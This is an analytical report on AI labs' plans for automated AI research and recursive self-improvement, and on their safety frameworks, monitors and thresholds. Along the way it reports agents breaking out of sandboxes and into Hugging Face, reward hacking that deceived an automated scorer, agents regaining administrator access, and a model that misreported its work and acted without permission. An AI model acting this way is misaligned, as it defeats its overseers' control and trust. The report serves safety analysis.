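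These pauses are evidence that large companies can stop valuable work, which sceptics of voluntary restraint have often doubted. However, the companies paused after failures, not because they had reached limits set in advance. "Confident" is also a weak condition for restarting, because outsiders cannot tell what results would justify that confidence or rule it out. Under staged testing, the companies would name the tests that the new safeguards must pass and, preferably, who outside the company would check the results.

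### What carries over to improvement loops

OpenAI had given the agents behind the Hugging Face breach hacking tasks, removed safeguards and unintentionally included problems with no solution. The breach therefore does not show how often research agents would attack outside systems during ordinary work. It also isn't evidence that the agents wanted to escape human control, because the deception investigators found was aimed at the automated scorer, and OpenAI saw little sign of attempts to fool human reviewers.

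The long-horizon model's contest entry is closer to what an automated laboratory would do. Its task was to improve the training of a language model, but it still broke out of its sandbox because two sets of instructions conflicted about where to post the result. Such conflicts are common in real research, so a project would not avoid the problem by keeping its agents away from hacking tasks.

OpenAI's training process also shows how a containment failure can get into a model's weights. The research model was trained while agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet. OpenAI later reviewed the training and found that agents had earned rewards for going around limits. One agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original, but it found a way to reach the original, copied it and received full credit, so training reinforced the behaviour. Over one training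 run, agents probed beyond their permitted environment more often. The overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed about the same, but its more serious forms increased sharply.

People had designed that training, and no agent chose its successor. But the sequence had most of the steps by which a fault would persist in an improvement loop: a gap in the environment, a score that rewards using it, and a later model that is more likely to look for gaps. OpenAI could interrupt the sequence because people decided what to train next, but in a loop that made this decision from scores alone, the scores would have favored continuing.

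Faults can also pass between systems without training. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in the shared service and used it to regain administrator access. Going back to an older, safer model would not have removed that material. The rollback methods that worked in Zhang and colleagues' experiments restored a program, but an automated laboratory would also have to restore the program's surroundings, including caches, stored notes and passwords.

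The time engineers have to find a fault before a new version can inherit it depends on the length of a generation. OpenAI took nine days to connect its agents to the breach, and a loop that produced a new version every day would have gone through nine generations by then. Each could have inherited the fault through its weights or its environment, so engineers would have to check all nine before they could safely restart from any of them.

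## OpenAI's plan for an automated AI researcher

OpenAI, whose agents broke into Hugging Face, is also building a system to automate much of AI research. The plan goes back to July 2023, when the company announced its Superalignment team, led by its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, and the researcher Jan Leike. Alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. The team was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher, check it, and then scale it up with large amounts of computing power to help align systems far more capable than people. OpenAI gave the project four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement.

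### The Superalignment plan

The team started from a weakness in existing methods. Developers trained models partly on people's judgements of their answers, but people would struggle to judge the work of a system much more capable than themselves. The announcement proposed this sequence:

1. Train the researcher with a method that scales. AI systems would help people judge other systems' work, and the team would study how models carry over what they learn from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.
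2. Validate it by searching automatically for bad behaviour and for internal processes that might cause it.
3. Stress-test the methods by deliberately training misaligned models and confirming that the methods detect them.

Planting faults is good failure analysis because it measures how often faults are detected. The announcement also named two assumptions that might stop holding as models improved: that models would generalise well in use, and that they could not detect and undermine their supervision during training. But it did not specify a test result that would make OpenAI stop scaling up the researcher.

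Critics thought the plan was circular, since people would have to know that the automated researcher was aligned before they could trust its work on alignment. Leike answered that checking research is usually easier than doing it, and that the automated researcher need only be about as capable as a person. Yudkowsky had argued in 2022 that people could not reliably tell whether a powerful system's proposals were safe by inspecting them. The disagreement is about how easily people can check alignment research. It can be harder to check than a proof, because a flawed training method may look fine until someone applies it to a stronger model.

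In December 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues on the team published an experiment on this problem, in which a weak model supervised a stronger one. They measured how much of the gap between the two the strong model closed:

performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

The ceiling is the strong model's score when it trains on correct answers. If the supervisor scores 60, the ceiling is 90 and the strong model scores 84 after training on the supervisor's answers, the strong model has recovered 80 per cent of the gap. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2 and an adjusted training method, GPT-4 performed about as well as GPT-3.5 on standard language tasks. The results were much weaker when models were trained to judge a chat assistant's answers, a task closer to that of an evaluator in an improvement loop.

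Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, ten months into the four-year plan, and the company dissolved the team. Inkeybit quotes Leike as writing that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". According to Longterm Wiki, the team never received all the computing power it was promised. An FMEA of the plan would have needed a row for safety work losing its resources while capability work continues.

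### The research intern

OpenAI now plans to build an automated researcher that works on AI in general, including alignment, whereas the Superalignment team had wanted one for alignment. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, quotes chief scientist Jakub Pachocki's vision of "a whole research lab in a data center". In October 2025, chief executive Sam Altman set deadlines of September 2026 for an intern-level assistant and March 2028 for a more capable researcher, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*.

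OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, published on 6 September 2026, announced that the company had, by its own measurements, reached its goal of building an "intern". OpenAI uses the term to mean a system that can complete clearly specified research tasks under human direction, including some that would take an experienced researcher a few days. People still set priorities, judge which results to pursue, and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy a system.

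| Measurement | Result | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Agents' working time | 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human labour | Counts running time, not useful results |
| Median researcher's use of coding agents | More than $600 a day at public prices | Counts spending |
| Experiments per active experimenter | Highest since tracking began in January 2025 | Available computing power also grew |
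| Successful tasks of 4–8 hours | Over half involved at least one human intervention | Leaves out tasks with an uncertain outcome |

The last row is the most informative because it shows whether agents finish the work and how far the system is from working alone. An agent that completes 40 per cent of such tasks without help would complete five in a row only about 1 per cent of the time, if the tasks are independent. An AI classifier decided which tasks had succeeded, and the tasks it could not classify may be the ones where research quality is hardest to judge.

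The intervention rate also matters for safety, because a person who steps in to correct an agent has a chance to notice it doing something it shouldn't. As agents improve, people will step in less often. OpenAI will reasonably count this as progress, but it will also lose some of its informal monitoring.

*Research acceleration* also contains some of the best published evidence on what happens when a company restricts a model. In August, OpenAI limited work on GPT-6 Astra, its flagship model, to more secure environments. Over the following week, computing power for RL work on Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, while the allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, offsetting about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that the other models already had nearly three times the allocation of Astra-class models, and that total computing power for RL work fell by only about 2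 per cent. The restriction may well have reduced risk, since the other models were probably less dangerous, but a plan that relies on pausing work on a model has to specify what will happen to the freed computing power.

OpenAI acknowledges that it does not yet know how to reach full, aligned RSI safely. In a later post on international standards, it wrote that fully autonomous RSI "is not happening today" and that nobody should pursue it until it can be done safely, as Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports. It also proposed shared measures of progress towards RSI, as well as human oversight rules that would trigger an immediate review, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026).

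### Pachocki's case for slowing down

On the day OpenAI announced its intern, it published *An Alien Mind*, an essay by Pachocki (2026) that called for extreme caution. Pachocki expects the current speed of progress to be sustainable into recursive self-improvement and worries that nobody is prepared for the consequences.

He begins his argument by noting that developers make these systems by repeating a simple optimisation step many times with enormous computing power, and that the result is too complex for anyone to understand fully. Developers can reward a model for behaving well during training, but it may not behave well in situations the training did not cover. In the Hugging Face breach, the agents mostly kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking other limits. Developers can also try to draw on good behaviour in the text a model first learned from, but enough later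 training on very hard objectives can teach the model to bend its well-meaning reasoning to justify whatever achieves the goal.

There is no satisfactory theory of when good behaviour will generalise, so Pachocki considers the ability to test alignment arguably more important than alignment techniques. OpenAI mainly tests alignment by reading the reasoning that models write down, but its evaluations indicate that this is becoming less reliable. He concludes that confidence in safety must limit scaling. He wants widely mandated safety standards, enforced by auditors, governments or international bodies, and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common until these exist. He thinks no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer.

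Even so, Pachocki wants to build the automated researcher and work with it on the alignment problem. In a commentary also titled *An Alien Mind*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reads the essay as ultimately counting on automated alignment researchers. A Chinese commentary, 虎嗅网's *我们不能被硅谷“AI刹车论”吓住* (2026), makes the old charge of circularity against the new plan: if people can no longer rely on reading a model's reasoning, how will they understand the researcher they build to solve that problem?

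The plan is not strictly circular. People have often used tools they did not fully understand, as the commentary concedes, and a moderately capable automated researcher might help align a slightly better one while people can still check its work. But this depends on monitoring staying good enough for long enough, which Pachocki doubts. He also observes that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than hard-to-measure ones. Success in alignment research is harder to measure than the speed of a training run, so automation will probably accelerate capability work first. OpenAI could counter this by reserving computing power for alignment, but it promised to do so in 2023 and apparently did not.

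虎嗅网 also objects that a company cannot convincingly call for a slowdown while arguing that it must stay at the front. Pachocki's strongest reason for continuing quickly is that people will need capable, aligned AI to protect infrastructure from other AI. That is a reason to build defensive systems, but a company could build those without giving its most capable models a growing role in their own development. The commentary's advice that China should not slow down does not follow from the contradiction it identifies.

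### The self-improvement thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* comes closest to a numerical limit on self-improvement. It covers abilities that could lead to severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The April 2025 version has two thresholds for AI self-improvement.

| Level | What the model can do | What OpenAI must do |
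|---|---|---|
| High | Help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024 | Meet its High standard for security |
| Critical | Act as a superhuman research scientist, or produce a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Halt further development until it has specified safeguards and security that meet a Critical standard |

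OpenAI measures progress with automated tests and investigates further where necessary. The tests in its published safety reports have included reproducing research papers, entering machine-learning competitions, and solving problems that had delayed OpenAI's own projects. A Safety Advisory Group evaluates the models and reports to the company's leadership and to a committee of the board, according to *All the Lab's AI Safety Plans*.

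The High requirement is narrow because security controls mainly protect a model from theft. Theft is a serious danger, but the controls would not reveal whether the model was introducing faults into its successor. Many interns working at once might reach the High threshold, even though an intern sounds less capable than a mid-career engineer, because the threshold concerns the combined effect on all researchers. *Research acceleration* doesn't place the intern on the scale.

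One of the framework's two indicators for the Critical level would give a late warning. It requires a sustained pace of producing each model generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, for example in four weeks. A company that waited three months to confirm that this pace was sustained would already have produced about three generations. The other indicator, a superhuman research scientist, could give an earlier warning, but people would need a way to score research that is better than their own.

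The framework also dates from a time when companies worried mainly about releasing finished models. Altman made this point about older safety policies in September, according to Mediafax's *Sam Altman se alătură șefului Anthropic și cere un ritm mai lent*. He said OpenAI now writes explicit safety assessments before any training run it expects to increase capabilities significantly. A laboratory that automates its own research needs these earlier checks, because a model can affect its successors even if it is never released.

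### Safety cases for training

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for such assessments. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier RL run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only RL training and, as The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* points out, exclude internal and external deployment.

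The documentation has to support claims about alignment training, containment and monitoring.

| Claim | Evidence | How the evidence could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Training does not teach the model to misbehave | Reviews of training tasks by people and agents, adjusted graders, alignment tests, measures of whether the model recognises a test | A model may behave well only when it recognises a test |
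| The model cannot get out | Repeated attacks on the sandbox, the infrastructure around it and every service the model can touch | The next version may be a better attacker |
| Staff will notice misbehaviour and stop it | High detection rates for known kinds of misbehaviour, time limits for answering alerts | The model may misbehave in a new way |

Several items in the plan respond to failures OpenAI had already seen. Agents would find and repair faulty training tasks, so that a model doesn't earn rewards for cheating. OpenAI would use versions of the model from the training run itself to attack the sandbox, which gives a more realistic test than weaker attackers would. It would keep records of agents' actions in storage that nobody can edit. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert within a set time, the run would pause automatically, so in a repeat of 27 June, pausing the run would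 not depend on the judgement of whoever was on call.

IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describes a requirement that developers be able to trace every later use of a misaligned model, such as generating data or grading other models, and remove the effects of its output if necessary. This addresses the main way a fault could pass between generations through the weights. The requirement will be difficult to meet in practice, because if a later model has already learned from that output, the developer might have to return to an earlier version and repeat the run.

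卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* gives the fullest account of who judges the case. After the training team writes it, another staff member looks for holes in the argument, estimates the risk independently, and writes a dissent report. The training team must respond to the report. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head or vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can veto the run. Internal oversight bodies can read the documents, and auditors get enough access to verify them. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, the company must be ready to pause every affected run.

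The dissent report makes failure-mode analysis a routine part of the plan, and the vetoes let one worried executive stop a run. But two of the three named approvers lead the research that a veto would delay. OpenAI tries to offset this by holding senior leaders accountable for the safety case in their performance reviews. That helps only if the company also rewards them for stopping a run that would probably have turned out fine.

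Mowshowitz gives the guidelines qualified praise in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. He thinks that fully implementing them would put OpenAI far ahead of where it is now, but would not provide an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about relying on a list of risks. The antibiotic study at the start of this report supports that concern, since two teams of clinicians left out missed doses. He would also count any attempt at misbehaviour as an incident, even if a safeguard prevented it or the model gave up for strategic reasons. This change would be useful because even a harmless, blocked attempt is evidence about what the model will do when a safeguard fails.

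### Monitoring Astra

GPT-6 Astra poses a particular difficulty for the monitoring claim. Reasoning models write out a chain of thought, in which they plan before they act. OpenAI has tried to reward only the outcome, not the chain of thought, so that training gives the model no direct reason to hide a bad plan. For the same reason, the safety-case guidelines would prevent the automated graders that mark a model's work from seeing its reasoning.

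Pachocki says that this kind of monitoring remains critical for studying Astra-class models but is becoming less reliable, for several reasons. Models now mix their reasoning with tool use and with messages to people and other AI systems. Developers have to supervise many of these exchanges, which blurs the line they were trying to keep between the exchanges and the reasoning. Models are also getting better at reasoning about their own reasoning and manipulating it. And better initial training has made them much more capable without any written reasoning, so a monitor may have nothing to read.

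A monitor's performance can therefore fall even if nobody changes the monitor. Suppose it catches 95 per cent of bad actions when the model has written down its plan, and 60 per cent when it has not. If the model writes down nine plans in ten, the overall detection rate is

0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 91.5%.

In this invented example, if a later model writes down only half of its plans, the share of bad actions that the monitor catches falls from 91.5 to 77.5 per cent. A team that tested the monitor only on records from the older model would still report 91.5 per cent and base its safety case on that outdated figure.

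OpenAI monitors its model's internal activity as well as its written reasoning. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a system in which classifiers inspect this activity at every token, or small piece of text, that the model produces. They pass suspicious cases to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it monitors. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. Staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so the response should take about an hour, which would have been fast enough to interrupt the Hugging Face breach.

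These classifiers might catch a model that writes nothing down, which makes them the most promising answer to Astra's weaker monitorability. But they too must distinguish harmful activity from ordinary work, and a classifier tuned to one model's internal patterns may do worse on the next. A safety case for each new model would need new detection tests, preferably with planted misbehaviour that does not appear in the written reasoning. Training misaligned models on purpose, as the Superalignment team planned, would be a good way to produce these tests.

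### The release that OpenAI cancelled

Testing did prevent the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI had planned to release it in October 2026 but shelved it in late September, less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out. Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal interview with Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, who said that the new version had got worse in two respects. It was more deceptive, and did not always tell users honestly what it had or hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes turned to outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

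The result contradicts the assumption that a better system keeps its predecessor's good behaviour. Pachocki had described GPT-6 Astra as significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, but GPT-6.1 Astra reversed that trend. An improvement loop that selected on task performance alone might have kept GPT-6.1 Astra, since a model that never stops to ask permission can finish more work. If the model also misreported what it had done, a supervisor would find it harder to learn how it had finished the work.

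This is good evidence that OpenAI will drop a planned product when tests go badly, but weaker evidence about what it will do when commercial and safety reasons conflict. Altman called the decision part of the normal course of business, because the model would not have been good for users. Dishonesty about finished work annoys customers, so OpenAI had both commercial and safety reasons to drop the model. A model that was excellent for customers but introduced subtle faults into research code would be a harder test of the company's commitment.

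Cancelling a public release also doesn't by itself keep a model out of research. Staff could still use it to write code, generate training data or grade another model, and in an improvement loop these uses matter more than the public release. OpenAI hopes to train later GPT-6 models from the same base model. This could be a sensible way to undo the faults if they came from training done after the base model. But the next version could inherit any faults that came from the base model itself, and OpenAI would have to repeat the tests for deception and overreach to find out.

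In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a wider set of checks. It requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal deployment, and another before external deployment. This is true staged testing, because passing a review gives the model more access. During research, OpenAI now relies mainly on containment and monitoring, and keeps frontier training off the live internet. Teams of its strongest models repeatedly try to escape or to contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI also evaluates how easy a model is to monitor, both during training and before deployment.

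### Outside assessors and capability limits

OpenAI has begun to let outsiders check these claims. In September, OpenAI published principles under which independent assessors could examine its safety cases, its tests for self-improvement and other dangerous abilities, and its investigations of serious incidents. On 16 November it signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that Apollo would place six people in the company for four months to assess whether:

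- training gave models a reason to subvert their developers;
- strong tests could provoke subversion;
- models had attempted it during internal use;
- the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

The last question matters most for Astra, because a reassuring answer to the third means little if nobody could have seen an attempt. Apollo will publish its methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but it may not remove material just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect readers' ability to judge its findings. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that their access falls short of Altman's September pledge to give outside evaluators the same access as employees.

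By 1 December, OpenAI had gone further and proposed limits on how far AI should exceed human abilities. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argued that even a fully aligned system could slip out of human control if it became too capable for people to understand. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a capability threshold, and the thresholds could move as confidence in safety techniques grew. The main measure would be perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text:

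perplexity = exp(−(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens in the text and pᵢ is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token before seeing it. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, and a better model has a lower figure.

A perplexity-based measure is hard to game by cheating on tasks, but it misses much of what self-improving systems change. The Darwin Gödel Machine more than doubled its coding score without changing its model's weights, so the model's perplexity would have stayed the same. Pachocki acknowledges that perplexity does not capture gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published figures, which it calculated with internal code.

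The proposed test for crossing the first threshold is more useful, because it would focus on whether people can still monitor the model. If OpenAI applied it strictly, a fall in monitorability like the one Pachocki reports could stop OpenAI from going ahead with a more capable model. OpenAI has left open how anyone would enforce the limits and what role governments would have.

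## Anthropic's account of Claude building its successors

OpenAI's published figures mostly count how much work its agents do. Anthropic also tries to measure whether such work speeds up AI progress, and has set a threshold for how much acceleration it would consider dangerous. In *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026 by the company's research arm, the Anthropic Institute, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark argue that AI already accelerates its own development and that full RSI could arrive sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

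### Three futures

The essay describes three ways that things could go:

- **The trend stalls.** Research judgement may turn out to be something that more computing power and data can't produce, or chips and electricity may run short. Existing models would still change the economy as more people used them.
- **People direct and Claude does the rest.** AI development becomes largely automated, but people choose the research directions and judge the results.
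- **The loop closes.** AI systems design and train their successors, and computing power sets the pace. People mainly oversee and verify the work.

Anthropic considers a stall unlikely because none of the abilities it measures has levelled off. It thinks its evidence points to the middle scenario, where the main bottleneck is people's ability to check the work. Its staff already can't review code as fast as Claude writes it.

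The most serious failure the essay describes is people losing control of a closed loop in which models build their successors. Today's models are occasionally misaligned, and misalignment could become more frequent and less understood as the loop continues. Anthropic's reward-hacking study makes this more plausible, since models that learned to exploit their training rewards also misbehaved more widely. Anthropic adds that it may be impossible to build tools that show whether the problem is getting better or worse.

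A simple model shows why that could be hard. Let mₜ be the share of actions in which generation t misbehaves, g the factor by which this share would grow from one generation to the next without any correction, and c the fraction of the misbehaviour that developers remove. Then

mₜ₊₁ = g(1 − c)mₜ.

As an invented example, suppose that the rate starts at 0.01 per cent and g is 1.5. If developers remove 40 per cent of the problem each time, the rate shrinks by a tenth per generation and falls to about 0.001 per cent after twenty generations. If they remove only 20 per cent, it grows by a fifth per generation and reaches about 0.38 per cent. But after three generations, a test of 10,000 actions would find an average of 0.7 failures in the first case and 1.7 in the second, which is too few to tell them apart. The essay doesn't estimate g or c, or name a test result that would make Anthropic stop.

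Anthropic's account raises the possibility that the models would be wise enough to halt development themselves if they could not solve alignment. Anthropic doesn't rely on this, and it shouldn't, because a model with a hidden fault is the one least likely to halt.

### The figures from inside the company

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a few per cent before February 2025. The typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. In a March survey of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with the model Mythos Preview as they would without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower.

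Anthropic also reports on how well Claude does research. It gives each new model the code for training a small AI system and asks it to make the code run faster without failing fixed correctness checks. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to about 52 times with Mythos Preview in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to achieve a 4-times speed-up. The 52-times figure depends heavily on how slow the starting code was, so it is more useful for comparing models than on its own.

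Choosing what to do next is harder to score. Anthropic found 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models the work up to that point, and asked each for a next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, compared each suggestion with the researcher's choice. It preferred the suggestion 51 per cent of the time for Opus 4.5 and 64 per cent for Mythos Preview. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's next move was strong, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. This lower figure makes it less likely that the judge simply favours other Claude models. It also shows that Mythos Preview's 64 per cent, which comes only from moments when the researcher had chosen badly, doesn't mean it has better research judgement than people.

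Claude models also judge whether coding sessions succeeded, and they review every proposed change to the company's code. A retrospective analysis found that the automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on Anthropic's chat site and missed the rest. When related models act as author, reviewer and judge, they may also miss the same faults. If the author lets through 10 per cent of a certain kind of fault, a reviewer that independently misses 10 per cent of those leaves 1 per cent, while a reviewer that misses the same faults as the author leaves all 10 per cent.

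People may also lose track of the work. One employee wrote that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". That is one person's remark, but a plan that moves people from doing research to overseeing it needs a way to measure whether they still understand it, and none of the essay's figures measures this.

### How much of the research Claude leads

In September, Anthropic published an index of how far it has automated its own AI research. The index grades work by Claude's level of autonomy. At level AL4, Claude "leads" the work under human supervision. Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August.

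This measure is more useful to an RSI project than a count of lines of code, but Claude's share can rise without people handing over any of their existing work. Suppose people led 100 projects in February and the same 100 in August, when Claude also led 35 that nobody would otherwise have started. Claude's share would then be 35 out of 135, or 26 per cent. Something like this may partly explain the rise, since Claude does take on work that staff would have left undone. In April it made more than 800 fixes for one class of software error, a job the supervising engineer thought would have taken a person four years.

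Anthropic acknowledges that it used its own models for the ratings. A model that overstates how complete its work is could also overstate its role in leading that work. Anthropic could test this the same way it tested the judge of next steps, by having people rate a random sample without seeing the model's ratings. "Under human supervision" can cover anything from a researcher who reads every result to one who glances at a summary, so the index would be more useful for safety if it came with a measure of how often supervisors catch planted mistakes.

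### The twofold threshold

Anthropic's limit on research automation is part of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), the company's framework for catastrophic risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are one model with two sets of safeguards, gives two conditions. A model reaches the threshold if either holds:

- **Substitution:** it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost.
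- **Dramatic acceleration:** AI progress speeds up dramatically, probably because of automated research. In practice, Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling of its pace of progress that it can attribute to AI.

A doubling of progress is a much higher bar than a doubling of each person's output. Anthropic's essay refers to Amdahl's law, a rule from computing which says that the slowest parts of a process limit its overall speed. If AI makes a fraction p of the work k times as fast, the whole process speeds up by

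S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k).

If Claude makes half of the work four times as fast, overall research goes 1.6 times as fast. To double the overall speed, Claude would have to make two-thirds of the work four times as fast. If Claude can help with only half of the work, no improvement to Claude can more than double the overall speed. Anthropic's staff could therefore be right that their output rose fourfold, and the company could also be right that overall progress sped up less than twofold.

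Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, concludes that the model has not reached the threshold. Its research abilities are at or slightly above those of Mythos 5.1, it is still far from able to replace research staff, and internal measures show no sustained doubling attributable to AI. The earlier card explains more fully how Anthropic reaches such a conclusion.

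The most important evidence comes from staff who used Mythos 5.1 every day before its release. They found that it often stated guesses as facts, exaggerated how complete its work was, failed to verify important claims and ignored key instructions. Anthropic lists these as reasons the model can't replace a researcher. They are also failure modes for a researcher that builds its own successor, because a release decision could easily rest on a false report that a check was complete. Even a model too weak to cross the threshold can put faults into its successor.

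Anthropic used to rely more on automated research tests, but recent models have beaten the best human results on many of them, and the company did not run them for Mythos 5.1. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 5*, complains that the autonomy evaluations are saturated and that Anthropic is "going on vibes". The complaint is a little unfair, since months of daily use can reveal weaknesses that a short test would miss. But outsiders can't check the impressions staff form from that use, and the staff work for a company that wants to release the model.

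A newer test called CoBench partly addresses the complaint. It gives a model the code, logs, documents and messages from a past moment in Anthropic's history, and the model must find the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Another model marks the answer against the real cause. Anthropic thinks that a system capable of replacing its research staff would score at least 85 per cent, and it counts Mythos 5.1's result as evidence that the model could not replace them. Anthropic stated this target in advance, but CoBench covers diagnosing faults, not choosing what to study. Mythos 5.1 also scored slightly below Opus 5, although staff found Mythos 5.1 somewhat more useful for this kind of work.

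Anthropic combines many benchmarks into one capability index to judge whether progress is accelerating. Mythos 5 scored 159.5, Opus 5 scored 160.7 and Mythos 5.1 scored 162.0 (95 per cent confidence interval 158.2 to 169.0). That interval is over four times as wide as the gap between the highest and lowest scores, so the index could reveal a large jump but not a modest change of pace. There was a large jump with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic interprets as a one-time shift because later models have improved at about the old rate. That fits the data so far, but Anthropic could say the same after another jump, so it should decide in advance how many jumps would count as acceleration.

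A steady trend can also hide a growing dependence on AI. Anthropic believes its use of recent models has been a key factor in keeping progress at its present rate. Suppose progress would have fallen to half its old speed without AI because the remaining problems are harder. AI would then be doubling the pace relative to progress without it, but the trend line would look ordinary. Whether this counts as a "twofold acceleration attributable to AI" depends on the baseline, and it is unclear from the public documents which baseline applies.

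Outsiders have little chance of working out how much Anthropic's AI development is accelerating, because Anthropic has removed many of its leading indicators of acceleration from the public version of its risk report as too sensitive. The most recent months matter most in a fast self-improvement loop, but Anthropic also says that its indicators lag, so it would have difficulty measuring very recent acceleration.

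### The outside tests

METR, which also investigated the Hugging Face breach, tested both models for Anthropic before their release. For Mythos 5.1, it reviewed scores on 212 benchmarks, interviewed an employee and ran three tasks of its own. The model did particularly well on a low-budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun. It fell below expert level on the two tasks that required the most judgement, an open-ended research report and a set of conceptual arguments. METR concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but would still speed up researchers noticeably.

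METR (2026) had ten working days of access to Opus 5.5 and tested it on five tasks. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate Anthropic's research, and whether AI had already done so during the model's development. The second question is a good addition because testing only the finished model cannot show how much its predecessors helped to build it. METR took no payment for the work, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. METR did not set out to check compliance with Anthropic's threshold or assess the model's alignment. Its tests therefore support the claim that Claude can't yet run the loop alone, but they do not show whether a fault could pass through the part that Claude already runs.

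### A policy without the old promise to pause

Version 3.0 of the RSP took effect on 24 February 2026. It is built around Frontier Safety Roadmaps, which set out planned safety work, and regular Risk Reports, which assess all of the company's models together. It also dropped Anthropic's earlier commitment to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version, the company would no longer pause if it had no significant lead over a competitor.

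Anthropic argues in its June essay that a pause by one company would change who was in front without slowing the field much, and could leave everyone less safe if less careful developers caught up. It would prefer an option for everyone to slow down together. Several well-funded laboratories in more than one country would have to stop under the same conditions and be able to verify that the others had stopped. This is harder than verifying an arms treaty, because a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo and uses general-purpose equipment. Anthropic says it expects it would slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

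The argument about rivals has some force, as Conitzer's games showed earlier, but it changes what the policy protects against. The old promise depended on whether Anthropic's safeguards were good enough. Under the new one, a model with inadequate safeguards could go ahead because a competitor was close behind, although the competitor's position doesn't make the model any safer. According to the essay, a credible pause needs an agreed trigger, a condition for lifting it and someone to adjudicate. Anthropic could specify all of these for its own systems without waiting for a treaty.

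The publication Transformer overstated the change when it called it "The end of voluntary pauses", since Anthropic suspended some evaluations and training in August after its models broke into outside systems. Other critics doubted the company's sincerity. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Anthropic was talking about a pause button while teaching its AI to build itself, and Fortune (2026) noted that the essay appeared as the company prepared to go public. These points don't refute the case for a joint slowdown, but they are a reason to want checks on the company that don't depend on its motives.

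Risk Reports are meant to provide some of those checks, and the first one drew useful criticism. METR (2026) reviewed the February report's section on automated research and found that Anthropic had counted a missing survey answer as a negative one. It recommended a larger sample, finer-grained answers and more leading indicators. METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but only because of evidence that appeared after Opus 4.6 came out, and it would probably have disagreed based on the report's evidence alone.

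Anthropic's argument was inadequate, although METR considered its conclusion correct. This is a serious fault in a safety case because the same argument might lead to approval of a later model for which the conclusion is wrong. Outside reviewers found the problem only in May, three months after the model's release, by which time a model in an improvement loop could have helped build its successor.

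Anthropic's February report also contains a risk-benefit determination, which weighs the risks of its models against the benefits of having Anthropic at the frontier. This test is easier to pass than a fixed limit, since a company can nearly always find large benefits in its own survival. The limits can also change. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists an updated threshold for automated research among the changes since the previous report. There may be good reasons to revise a threshold that nobody knew how to measure, but a reader following the loop over time would still want each new model assessed against the old wording as well.

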